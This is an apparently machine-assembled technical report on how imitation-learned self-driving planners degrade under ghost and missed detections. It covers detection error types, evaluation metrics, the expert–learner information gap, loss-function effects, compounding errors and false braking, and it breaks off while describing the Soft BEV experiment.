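# How imitation-learned driving planners degrade under false and missed detections

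## Imitation-learned planners and the detections they act on

A driving planner is the part of a self-driving system that outputs the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers can write its rules by hand or train it by imitation, which means fitting a neural network to reproduce the recorded driving of an expert, usually a human but sometimes a program in a simulator. On the road, the planner depends on a perception system that turns camera images, laser scans and radar returns into an estimate of what surrounds the car, and that estimate contains errors. It may include a pedestrian who does not exist, omit a stopped truck, or put a cyclist two metres from her real position. The car may then brake unnecessarily, brake too late, or hit something.

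### One planning cycle

The cycle starts with cameras, which record images, and lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces. A neural network called a detector converts this data into boxes, ideally one for each vehicle, pedestrian or other object. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", often a velocity, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a real object. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes across frames, so that the car ahead keeps one identity, and estimates each object's speed.

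The planner receives either a list of these objects or a bird's-eye-view grid, a top-down picture of the scene showing the objects and the map. It also receives the route and the ego state, which is the speed, acceleration and recent motion of the car being driven (the ego vehicle). It outputs waypoints, the positions the car should occupy at fixed moments in the near future, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking.

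*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner with typical time spans. It takes up to two seconds of tracked object history, along with traffic lights, a detailed map, speed limits and the route, and outputs a path for the next eight seconds. The simulator advances ten times a second, so if the planner replans at every step, the car drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan. A false object that lasts one frame can then directly spoil only one plan, although the object history and the tracker's speed estimates can carry its effect into later ones.

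### Copying the expert

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning: supervised learning on pairs of a recorded scene and the path the expert then drove. The planner that Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, built for their experiments is a plain example. Its inputs are the detected boxes *B*, a map *M*, the car's speed *v* and a navigation command *c* (straight, left or right). For *N* recorded scenes and *T* waypoints per plan, training adjusts the network's weights ω to minimise a loss of this form:

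$$L(\omega)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\hat{\tau}_i(t)-\tau_i(t)\right\|_1,\qquad \hat{\tau}_i=\pi_\omega(B_i,M_i,v_i,c_i)$$

Here π is the planner, τ̂ its planned path and τ the expert's, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences in position and heading. The loss has no collision term, so a metre of deviation adds the same amount to the loss whether it is on an empty road or towards a pedestrian. The boxes influence the weights only as far as they help to predict the expert's path. If the boxes in the training data are free of errors, learning to tolerate later errors does not lower the loss.

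Object-based planners take detected objects and a map as input; Cheng and colleagues call them "mid-to-mid". An end-to-end model maps sensor data to a driving plan inside one network, which also learns perception. UniAD, a widely used end-to-end model, blurs this distinction because it contains learned modules for tracking, mapping and forecasting whose output engineers can read. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) used this output by removing UniAD's learned planner and connecting sixteen hand-written planners to the same frozen perception.

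### Ghosts, misses and other detection errors

To count errors, evaluators first need a rule for matching detected boxes to real objects. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors on camera images, uses overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that overlaps every real object by 0.1 or less counts as a detection of something that isn't there. A box of the right class that overlaps a real object by between 0.1 and 0.5 counts as a real object detected in the wrong place. *nuScenes* (2019), a driving dataset whose conventions many later experiments follow, instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground.

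| Error | What it means |
|---|---|
| Ghost object (false positive) | A box where no real object exists |
| Missed object (false negative) | A real object that the detector does not report |
| Duplicate | A further box on an object that another box already covers |
| Wrong position | Distance between the box's centre and the true centre, in metres |
| Wrong heading | Angle between the box's direction and the true one |
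| Wrong size | One minus the overlap that remains after aligning position and heading |
| Wrong speed | Length of the difference between estimated and true velocity, in metres per second |
| Wrong class | A box in the right place with the wrong label |
| Flicker | A box that vanishes, reappears or jumps between frames while the real object does not |
| Delay | A box that was correct for an earlier moment |

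These categories overlap. The nuScenes benchmark uses matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so a detector that places a parked van five metres too far away is charged with both a false detection and a missed detection at every setting. The planner still receives one van, but with five metres more room for braking than there really is. Duplicates often come from distance errors too. Hanselmann and colleagues describe them as characteristic of camera-based detectors, which judge direction better than distance and may output several boxes for one car at different depths along the same line of sight.

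Speed errors often begin as small position errors. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors installed on a new vehicle, one of which updates an object's velocity by dividing its apparent displacement by the time between frames. If a box shifts by five centimetres, the object appears to move at 0.1 metres per second when frames are half a second apart, but at 0.5 metres per second when they are a tenth of a second apart. When the researchers ran this detector at ten frames a second, it assigned parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second. Updating at the original two frames a second removed the effect.

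Flickering detections can also cause tracking and forecasting errors. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows a case in which unstable confidence scores make boxes blink, so the tracker links the wrong boxes and produces an abnormal speed. In another, the box around a stationary vehicle shakes, which leads the forecasting software to predict that the vehicle will merge into traffic. The paper's Stability Index compares the same object in consecutive frames and multiplies the stability of its confidence score by the average stability of its position, size and heading. Across popular detectors, the index showed no evident correlation with standard accuracy measures, so a detector can rank well on accuracy and still flicker.

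Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, delayed perception data by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds in a simulated intersection where the crossing cars reached 54 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 4.4 or 8.7 metres before the controller, which was hand-written, receives its old position. The paper also distinguishes permanent errors, which last for a whole run, from intermittent ones, which come and go between cycles.

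An object can also be absent from the list without any mistake by the detector. A pedestrian behind a parked truck is occluded, so no detector could find her in that frame. A blind region is an entire area that the perception system fails to observe, for instance because of where the sensors sit on the car. Nascimento and colleagues simulated one by deleting every crossing vehicle inside a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide. Strictly, a missed object is one that the sensors registered but the detector did not report. The nuScenes rules partly enforce this distinction. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that the rules exclude from the score any object that returned no lidar or radar signal.

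A planner that receives only a list of boxes cannot distinguish these cases, because all of them leave the same gap in the list. "Perfect perception" can therefore mean either a correct list of everything visible or a correct list of everything present. The driving system in *Patronus* (2026) takes its objects directly from the simulator and filters them by distance but not by visibility, so its planner also receives the position of the pedestrian behind the truck.

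### Trading misses for ghosts

Two ratios summarise how many objects a detector misses and how many it invents. If TP is the number of correct boxes (true positives), FP the number of false ones, and *N* the number of real objects, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{N}$$

Precision is the share of reported boxes that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the confidence threshold. The following invented numbers are for a set of scenes with 100 real objects.

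| Confidence threshold | Objects found | Missed | Ghosts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 5 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 recovers eight objects and adds eighteen false detections. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on facts the table leaves out, especially where the boxes are. A false detection on the pavement may change nothing, while one missed car in the lane ahead may cause a crash. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual metric for detectors, does not settle the question either, because it averages precision over the whole range of recall and then over classes, whereas a car runs its detector at one threshold. Hanselmann and colleagues set theirs at 0.2. The same threshold can mean different things for different detectors, since each network distributes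 its scores differently.

A better detector can improve both ratios at once, but detecting a previously missed object does not always improve the driving. Pham and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and passed the boxes to a hand-written braking controller. In one scene, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but its position estimated from the image was inside the path, so the controller braked hard, which was a worse result than when the detector missed the bus.

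### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded scene, scores its plan, and then moves on to the next recorded moment regardless of the plan. The most common scores measure distance from the human driver's path. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between planned and driven positions over the planning horizon, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last waypoint. Collision rate is the share of scenes in which the planned path hits another object. Using boxes from one camera-based detector, Hanselmann and colleagues' imitation planner had an ADE of 1.23 metres, an FDE of 2.59 metres and a collision rate of 3.4% over three seconds.

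Collision rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Look* scored the same plans on nuScenes with two commonly used collision checks. The stricter one, which tests the car's true outline at every step, gave a collision rate of 0.14% for a hand-written planner and 0.53% for UniAD's learned planner. The coarser check reversed the order, giving 0.75% for the hand-written planner and 0.28% for UniAD, mostly because it misplaced the ego vehicle's box in two scenes where the car was standing still.

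In a closed-loop test the plan moves the car, in simulation or on a road, and the next input depends on where the car ended up. The other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or react to the ego vehicle through a simple car-following rule. nuPlan, a benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe, computes its closed-loop score for each scenario as

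$$\text{score}=\prod_{i} m_i\times\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers *m* cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress, and any of them can set the whole score to zero. The weighted terms *s* are time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). A car that brakes sharply for a false detection, gets no points for comfort and covers only 60% of the expected distance still scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.75 if everything else is in order. A car that misses a real vehicle and causes a serious collision scores 0. The formula therefore penalizes false braking only moderately, at least when no one hits the car from behind.

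Other closed-loop scores work similarly. HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, multiplies the share of the route completed by an average of safety and comfort scores along the way. The driving score of CARLA, an older open-source simulator, is route completion reduced by penalties for infractions. Success rate is the share of runs without a disqualifying failure. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a variant of nuPlan with more lifelike traffic, counts every scenario with a score above zero as a success.

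Good open-loop results do not guarantee good driving. When Cheng and colleagues gave their planner the car's own past motion, it scored 90 out of 100 in open loop and 57 in closed loop. A version with only the current position and heading scored 81 and 86. Zhu and colleagues trained a released planner further, which raised its open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809 but lowered its closed-loop success rate from 82.2% to 78.1% and raised its collision rate from 4.4% to 12.2%. The open-loop score covered the whole of each plan, but the car drove only about the first half-second before replanning, and slight excess speed in that part accumulated. Likewise, an open-loop test of detection errors can show that a false detection changes the plan, but not whether the car recovers once the false detection disappears.

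### Ranking planners on true objects

Most closed-loop results for object-based planners come from tests without realistic detection errors. The planners train and drive on ground-truth object positions, taken from a simulator or from careful labelling after the fact. The main example is nuPlan, which has 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. Software produced its object tracks offline, using past frames and also future frames, which a moving car doesn't have. Karnchanachari and colleagues present the resulting "very limited perception noise" as an advantage for evaluating planners, which it is when planning is evaluated alone. They also left out heavy rain and night driving because those conditions would have degraded the labels, but the same conditions would also degrade a detector on the road.

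The nuPlan team ran one small test in which they added noise to the boxes, shifting and resizing them by amounts based on the difference between offline and live detections. An imitation planner's closed-loop score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The loss was mild, but the noise, as they describe it, did not add false objects or remove real ones.

The practice persists in 2026. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) still describes nuPlan as the primary large-scale benchmark for closed-loop planning. *Mosaic* (2026) and *GRID-Planner* (2026), for example, both test new planners on nuPlan's standard Val14 set of 1,118 scenarios. *GRID-Planner* also uses the standard Test14-hard set, which contains scenarios on which PDM-Closed, a strong hand-written planner, did worst. Look, writing in November, observes that the strongest nuPlan planners all use ground-truth perception.

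There are exceptions. Pham and Ho fed two hand-written planners, including PDM-Closed, real detections from nuPlan's front camera, but only in open loop. Zhu and colleagues tested PDM-Closed and a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, in closed loop on a benchmark they built from a 51-minute downtown drive. They ran both planners first on true objects and then on the output of three detectors, each as released and as adapted to the new car. PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of events on true objects and in 71.4% to 82.4% on detected ones. Its at-fault collision rate rose from 6.9% to between 12.7% and 25.8%.

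Diffusion Planner did slightly better with four of the six detector settings than with true objects, where it succeeded in 56.8% of events. With the worst detector, it succeeded in 48.0%. *Patronus* treats scores on ground truth as an upper bound on what a system can achieve with real sensors. That holds here for PDM-Closed, the hand-written planner, but not for Diffusion Planner, the learned one. These results don't show that learned planners are robust to detection errors, because Diffusion Planner already failed in 43% of events with true objects, so many of its failures must have had other causes. PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from 33 points on true objects to between 17 and 24 on detected ones.

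## Why copying an expert with a perfect view misleads the planner

Behaviour cloning treats the expert's path as the correct answer to the planner's input, although the expert chose that path from different information. A human driver looks through the windscreen, and an expert program in a simulator reads the exact state of every vehicle. The planner receives a detector's boxes. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Through Ghosts*, describe the mismatch formally. If *s* is the true state of the scene, *o* the observation that the perception system makes of it, and π_e the expert, then training looks for weights θ such that

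$$\pi(o;\theta)\approx a=\pi_e(s)$$

The planner acts on *o*, but the expert that labels its training data acts on *s*. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), a paper on robot learning in simulated environments, gives a sufficient condition for a perfect copy: once *o* is fixed, nothing else the expert knows changes its action. This condition holds if *o* omits only the colour of the car ahead, but not if a pedestrian is missing from the object list. If the expert acts differently in two scenes that produce the same *o*, no planner that sees only *o* can match both actions, so the lowest achievable training loss is above zero.

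*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between expert and learner the imitation gap. (Cheng and colleagues use the same phrase for a separate problem, how inaccurately a controller follows a planned path.) Detection errors are only one source of the gap between expert and learner. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) mentions another, hand gestures at intersections, which human drivers understand but a self-driving car may not recognise.

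### Clean training objects and noisy ones

The mismatch has different effects depending on which objects the planner receives during training.

Suppose every box in the training data is real and every relevant object has a box. The planner then learns only to respond to each box as the expert responded to a real object. On the road, it brakes for a false box in its lane as it would for a real car, and if the detector misses a car, it drives as if the lane were empty. Adding the detector's confidence score to the input at that point would not help, because a planner that never had a false box in training has not learned to associate low scores with false boxes. The gap between the planner's input *o* and the true state *s* may be close to zero throughout training and open only when a detector replaces the true objects.

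If engineers record the detector's live output alongside the expert's driving, the same input appears with contradictory labels. In one recording the expert stops for a box twenty metres ahead, and in another the expert drives straight through it because nothing is there. Missed objects cause the opposite problem, since the expert brakes or swerves on what looks like an empty road. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, describes a similar case in robotics, where a person moves around an obstacle that the robot does not observe, and the robot learns to make the detour even when there is no obstacle. Noisy training data can therefore teach a planner to brake on an empty road even when the detector reports no object.

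Weihs and colleagues worked out what a learner does with contradictory labels. If it can represent any function of *o*, and training minimises cross-entropy (the standard loss for predicting a choice among discrete actions), the result is

$$\pi_{IL}(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_e(S)\mid f(S)=o\right]$$

where *f* turns a true state into an observation. The learner chooses each action with the expert's probability, averaged over all the scenes that look the same to the learner and weighted by how often they occur in training.

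This average can be a poor policy even when the expert is excellent. One of Weihs and colleagues' examples has four doors. The first is worth 1 point and opens with a code that the learner could find by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two lose 2 points each. The expert knows which door is best and always opens it. A perfect imitator doesn't know which one that is, so it picks among those three at random and averages −2/3 points. It never tries the code because the expert, who didn't need it, never did either.

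*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that a fully informed expert does not demonstrate how to gather information. Human drivers demonstrate some information gathering, such as creeping out of blind junctions because their own view is blocked. But they don't slow down to give a detector a few more frames on an uncertain detection, since they can see for themselves whether anything is there.

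### One doubtful box under different losses

The effect of the loss function is easiest to see in a small example. The derivation below was written for this report and uses invented numbers.

A car travels at 8 m/s and the detector reports a box in its lane. Boxes that look like this one are real with probability *p*. The expert stops if the object is real and continues at 8 m/s if it is not. The planner cannot tell the two cases apart and must output a single speed *u* between 0 and 8. Under squared error, the expected loss and its minimum are

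$$L_2(u)=p\,u^2+(1-p)(8-u)^2,\qquad u^*=8(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.7 the best speed is 2.4 m/s, which the expert would not choose in either case. Under absolute error the expected loss is

$$L_1(u)=p\,u+(1-p)(8-u)=8(1-p)+(2p-1)\,u$$

This is linear in *u*, so the minimum lies at one end of the range. The planner therefore outputs the median of the expert's speeds, stopping if *p* is above 0.5 and continuing at 8 m/s if *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.4, it drives at full speed towards a box that is real 40% of the time.

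Some planners learn a distribution over possible plans and sample one from it. If a fraction *p* of similar-looking detections are real and the expert stops only for those, a planner that has learned the frequencies correctly stops with probability *p*, whether or not the object is real. It drives at a real object in *p*(1 − *p*) of these encounters and stops for a false detection in (1 − *p*)*p* of them, or 24% each at *p* = 0.4. The two mistakes are equally common at any value of *p*, although driving at a real object is far worse.

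Compare this with a rule that takes the consequences into account. Let *C* be the cost of driving into a real object and *B* the cost of stopping for nothing, which should include the risk that the car behind fails to stop. Continuing has an expected cost of *pC* and stopping one of (1 − *p*)*B*, so the car should stop when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+C}$$

If a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is just under 0.01.

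| Probability that the box is real | Squared error | Absolute error | Sampling planner | Cost rule with *C* = 100*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.96 m/s | 8 m/s | Stops 0.5% of the time | Continues |
| 0.05 | 7.6 m/s | 8 m/s | Stops 5% of the time | Stops |
| 0.4 | 4.8 m/s | 8 m/s | Stops 40% of the time | Stops |
| 0.7 | 2.4 m/s | 0 m/s | Stops 70% of the time | Stops |

Neither the imitation losses nor the demonstrations contain *B* or *C*. An expert who can tell real objects from ghosts stops only for the real ones, whether a crash is twice or a thousand times as bad as a needless stop. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so no method can work out the ratio from them alone. An engineer can supply it by hand, by making the absolute error count *w* times as much when the planner is faster than the expert. The planner then stops when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), and setting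 *w* = *C*/*B* reproduces the cost rule.

The example omits that a real car can do more than stop or continue, and that the next few frames may show whether the box is real. Slowing to 2.4 m/s is then a reasonable hedge, and a collision at that speed has 9% of the energy of one at 8 m/s.

Experiments with a real model support this reading. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) studied TransFuser, an end-to-end model trained with absolute error in the CARLA simulator. The expert program used only four target speeds of 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h, but TransFuser's speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. The simple theory of the median predicts fewer intermediate speeds. The difference may arise because the model outputs future positions, which vary continuously with when the expert starts to brake.

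The averaging reduced collisions. When Jaeger and colleagues changed the model to predict a probability for each of the four speeds and drive at the most likely one, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. Driving at the probability-weighted average reduced this to 0.83, and the original model, which averaged implicitly, had a rate of 0.70. In the cases they illustrate, the model was uncertain about what a traffic light or a cyclist would do next, not about whether an object existed. Still, the results suggest that a planner that acts on the most likely case can be more dangerous than one that averages over the possibilities.

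### Restricting what the expert knows

If the expert's extra information causes the problem, removing some of it should produce better students. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) tested this in CARLA, starting from PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert that forecasts collisions from the true boxes and exact motion of other vehicles. PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the student's sensors cannot detect, and it passes others with very small margins because it knows their exact speeds.

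The modified expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view, allowing for weather and time of day, and obeys only traffic lights that the camera can capture. It brakes for visible hazards nearby as well as for computed collision courses. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same end-to-end model on the same amount of data from each expert. On Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about two kilometres, switching experts raised the student's driving score from 22.5 to 34.1. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The student improved without a better driver to copy, since the two experts drove about equally well, both scoring 73 on Longest6 v2.

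This is the most direct evidence that the information gap matters in driving, but it does not measure the effect of detection errors. The student used camera and lidar data, and nobody inserted ghost boxes or deleted real ones. Some changes to the expert removed hidden information, while others made it more cautious when perception was likely to be poor, which put part of the missing cost asymmetry into the demonstrations by hand. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two kinds. It also does not show that the method would work with human drivers, whose knowledge engineers cannot edit, and Nguyen and colleagues leave that question open.

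Research outside driving has also limited what the expert can see. Mammadov and colleagues train the expert on a representation that contains only what both expert and student can observe. They keep the expert's reward from influencing that representation, since it would let private information back in. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also automatically hides information from the expert that the student can't observe. *Racing the Clock* (2026), on robots that search for objects indoors, compares a fully informed planning expert with one that must search room by room under uncertainty. All three methods need an expert program that researchers can retrain or rewrite, so they can't be used when the expert is a fleet of human drivers.

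### How small mistakes compound

In closed loop, a mistake changes what the planner faces next. If the planner drifts half a metre to the left, or stops where the expert would have kept moving, it enters a situation that the recordings may not cover. Its next output is then less reliable and can take it further from the situations they do cover.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

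$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_e)+T^2\varepsilon$$

*J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the planner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. *T* is squared because the planner has *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with an average probability of ε, and may then incur the full cost at each of up to *T* remaining steps.

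A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds at ten steps a second, so *T* = 150. With ε = 0.001, the planner would average 0.15 mistakes per run if mistakes did not compound, but the bound allows an extra cost of up to 22.5 out of a maximum of 150. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 225, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum.

Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach this worst-case bound, but they also prove a tighter one for mistakes that are easy to correct. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, with ε now measured on the states that the planner itself reaches. *u* is small for braking lightly for a tenth of a second on most roads, but large for pulling out in front of an undetected car.

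Detection errors add to the mistakes that start this process. Extending Ross and Bagnell's argument gives a simple estimate, which is again an original derivation. Let ε be the planner's error rate with correct boxes, and let δ be the share of steps on the expert's route at which a detection error turns a correct action into a wrong one. The total error rate is then at most ε + δ, and

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_e)+T^2(\varepsilon+\delta)$$

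Better training on clean objects mainly lowers ε. One error can also lead to another. A car that has stopped for a falsely detected object is standing in an open lane, where the expert never stopped, so the recordings don't show when to set off again.

Cheng and colleagues' nuPlan experiments indicate how much compounding errors can degrade driving even when detection is perfect. They displaced the car at random in the training scenes, so that the planner would learn to recover, and recentred the coordinates on its new position. For a planner that received only the car's current position and heading, this raised the closed-loop score from 72 to 86. Displacement without recentring raised it only to 74. According to *LaWanle* (2026), most later-stage training of end-to-end driving models still uses recorded states rather than states the model has driven into.

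Theorists have since revised the quadratic bound in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the number of demonstrations needed can be independent of the length of the task when the learner is trained with a logarithmic loss. This loss trains the learner to assign high probability to the expert's actions. Their result requires a cap on the total reward and a learner that can represent the expert exactly. A planner that lacks the expert's information fails the second requirement. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that when the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, any method that adds up a loss for each step can suffer errors that grow with the length of the task. They list partial observability and privileged information among the possible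 causes. The information gap between expert and planner is therefore a reason that errors compound, in addition to being a problem in itself.

The original bound is of little use for driving planners with continuous outputs. It counts a speed of 7.99 m/s as a mistake if the expert drove at 8, so ε is close to 1 for almost any such planner. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead compare the size of errors in training and in use. They construct systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. Even there, a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can be larger in use than on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

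Simchowitz and colleagues found that the problem shrinks if the demonstrations are spread out enough, if the planner samples from a distribution, or if it carries out several actions between observations. A driving planner that replans ten times a second loses most of the benefit of carrying out several actions at a time.

### Would more demonstrations solve the problem?

More data improves imitation-trained driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a camera-based model on datasets of different sizes and tested it in open and closed loop. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises the outcome as roughly log-linear gains in both tests, so each doubling of the data yields about the same improvement. To conclude that enough data would also remove the damage from detection errors, one needs four further premises.

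Espinosa-Dice and colleagues attribute the difference between expert and learner to three causes: imperfect optimisation, too few demonstrations, and the learner's inability to represent the expert. More recordings reduce only the error from too few demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues' result shows that the rest can be large, since their student gained 11 points from different demonstrations, not additional ones.

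The new recordings would also have to contain the situations in which the planner fails. Adding more clean recordings would not supply these, because clean recordings contain no false or missed detections, and competent drivers rarely get into the states that a planner reaches after a mistake. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones, but a rare traffic scenario differs from a rare detector error. To collect both, a fleet would have to save its detector's original output as well as the corrected labels.

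A third premise, that the planner's input determines what the expert did, is false when the objects are noisy. In the example of the doubtful box, the squared error cannot fall below 64*p*(1 − *p*), which is 15.4 at *p* = 0.4, however many recordings there are. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), which studies the same gap in vision-language models, concludes that better fitting cannot close it while the student's representation stays fixed.

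A more informative input can reduce the error. If the confidence score divides these boxes into two equal groups, with 75% of the boxes real in the first and 5% in the second, the minimum squared error falls to 7.5. A planner trained on absolute error now stops for the first group, but it still drives at full speed towards every box in the second, including the 5% that are real.

The remaining premise is that the loss ranks mistakes by how much they matter. More data makes the planner's estimate of what the expert usually did more accurate, but it does not change how heavily the loss penalizes each mistake. Suppose detected boxes are real 40% of the time and nothing in the input distinguishes the real ones from the false ones. Even with unlimited recordings, a planner trained on absolute error would drive towards all of them at 8 m/s.

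## Ghost objects and false braking

A planner that learned only from correct boxes responds to a ghost object as it would to a real one. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s on an empty street and its planner outputs one waypoint every half second. With nothing ahead, the waypoints are 4 metres apart. The detector then falsely reports a stopped car 13 metres ahead. If the experts in the training data stopped about three metres short of stopped cars, the next plan ends after ten metres, and its first four waypoints are 3.6, 6.4, 8.4 and 9.6 metres away. The controller takes its target speed from the waypoint spacing, so it brakes at 3.2 m/s². When the false box disappears, the next plan's waypoints are 4 metres apart again and the car accelerates.

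If the ghost covers only one side of the lane, the waypoints may move sideways instead, because experts often steer around an object in that position.

### How long the car brakes

The speed lost depends on how long the ghost stays on the object list (*L*), how much time passes between plans (*R*) and how hard the car brakes (*a*). A planner without memory brakes from the first plan that includes the ghost until the first plan that does not. With ten plans a second, a ghost that stays on the list for 0.3 seconds affects three plans and slows the car by about 1 m/s.

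With only one plan a second, the same ghost falls between two plans seven times out of ten and has no effect. In the other three cases the car follows the spoiled plan for a full second and loses 3.2 m/s. For ghosts shorter than the planning interval, the average loss is therefore the same at both rates:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{speed lost}]=\frac{L}{R}\times aR=aL$$

Faster replanning replaces a few large losses of speed with many small ones. That matters for the traffic behind, because the distance the car loses grows with the square of the braking time. If the car brakes for *T* seconds and then returns to its old speed with acceleration *b*, it ends up behind its undisturbed position by

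$$d=\frac{aT^2}{2}+\frac{(aT)^2}{2b}=\frac{aT^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)$$

The table uses *a* = 3.2 m/s² and *b* = 1.6 m/s².

| Time on the object list | Loss at ten plans a second | Chance of any effect at one plan a second | Loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.3 m/s, 0.05 m | 10% | 3.2 m/s, 4.8 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.0 m/s, 0.4 m | 30% | 3.2 m/s, 4.8 m |
| 1 s | 3.2 m/s, 4.8 m | 100% | 3.2 m/s, 4.8 m |
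| 2 s | 6.4 m/s, 19.2 m | 100% | 6.4 m/s, 19.2 m |

A tracker removes the shortest ghosts from the object list and can prolong the others. Many trackers report an object only after several detections in a row and keep reporting it for a while after the last one. If confirmation takes 0.2 seconds and the tracker holds a lost object for 0.5 seconds, a ghost that the detector outputs for 0.1 seconds never reaches the planner, but one that it outputs for 0.3 seconds stays on the list for 0.6 seconds.

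### Discomfort, rear-end crashes and swerves

If the driver behind does not react, the following car gets closer by the distance lost. For a 0.3-second ghost at ten plans a second, that is 40 centimetres, and only the passengers are likely to notice. For a two-second ghost, it is 19 metres, which is more than a two-second following gap at 8 m/s, so the driver behind has to brake too.

If the first of two cars travelling at speed *v* brakes to a standstill and the second brakes equally hard after a reaction time τ, the second needs a gap of at least *v*τ to avoid a collision. At 8 m/s and a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, this is 14 metres. Drivers often follow more closely than that. They can often anticipate braking from what they see further ahead, such as a queue or a red light, but they cannot see a ghost object.

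Swerves become dangerous over a similar range of durations. A car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. If it steers away from a ghost with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then corrects equally hard, it moves 18 centimetres. If it steers away for one second before correcting, it moves two metres and enters the next lane. The experiments and investigations below measured braking far more thoroughly than swerving, so little is known about how often ghosts make learned planners swerve.

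### The Soft BEV experiment

The founding study of ghosts in imitation learning is a 2020 paper by Bühler and colleagues. They collected 175,000 training frames from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated CARLA town and used them to train two planners with identical networks. Each planner received a bird's-eye grid of the road, traffic lights and objects, along with the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned to output the autopilot's waypoints under an absolute-error loss.

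One planner was trained on the true objects and the other on objects with simulated detector noise. To simulate the noise, the software gave each real object a confidence score drawn from a distribution concentrated at high values. With 10% probability, it also placed a ghost object near the car and drew its score from a distribution concentrated at low values.

The second planner took as input what the paper calls a Soft BEV (bird's-eye view) grid. An ordinary grid marks each cell as occupied or empty, with a separate layer for each type of object. A Soft BEV grid fills occupied cells with the detection's confidence score, so a likely pedestrian gets higher values than a doubtful one. During training, the autopilot stops for real objects, which mostly have high scores, and drives through ghosts, which mostly have low ones. The network can therefore learn from the scores which detections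 to ignore.

As in the earlier doubtful-box example, the absolute-error loss probably taught the network something close to a threshold at even odds. Unlike a threshold that an engineer sets, this one could vary with the box's position.

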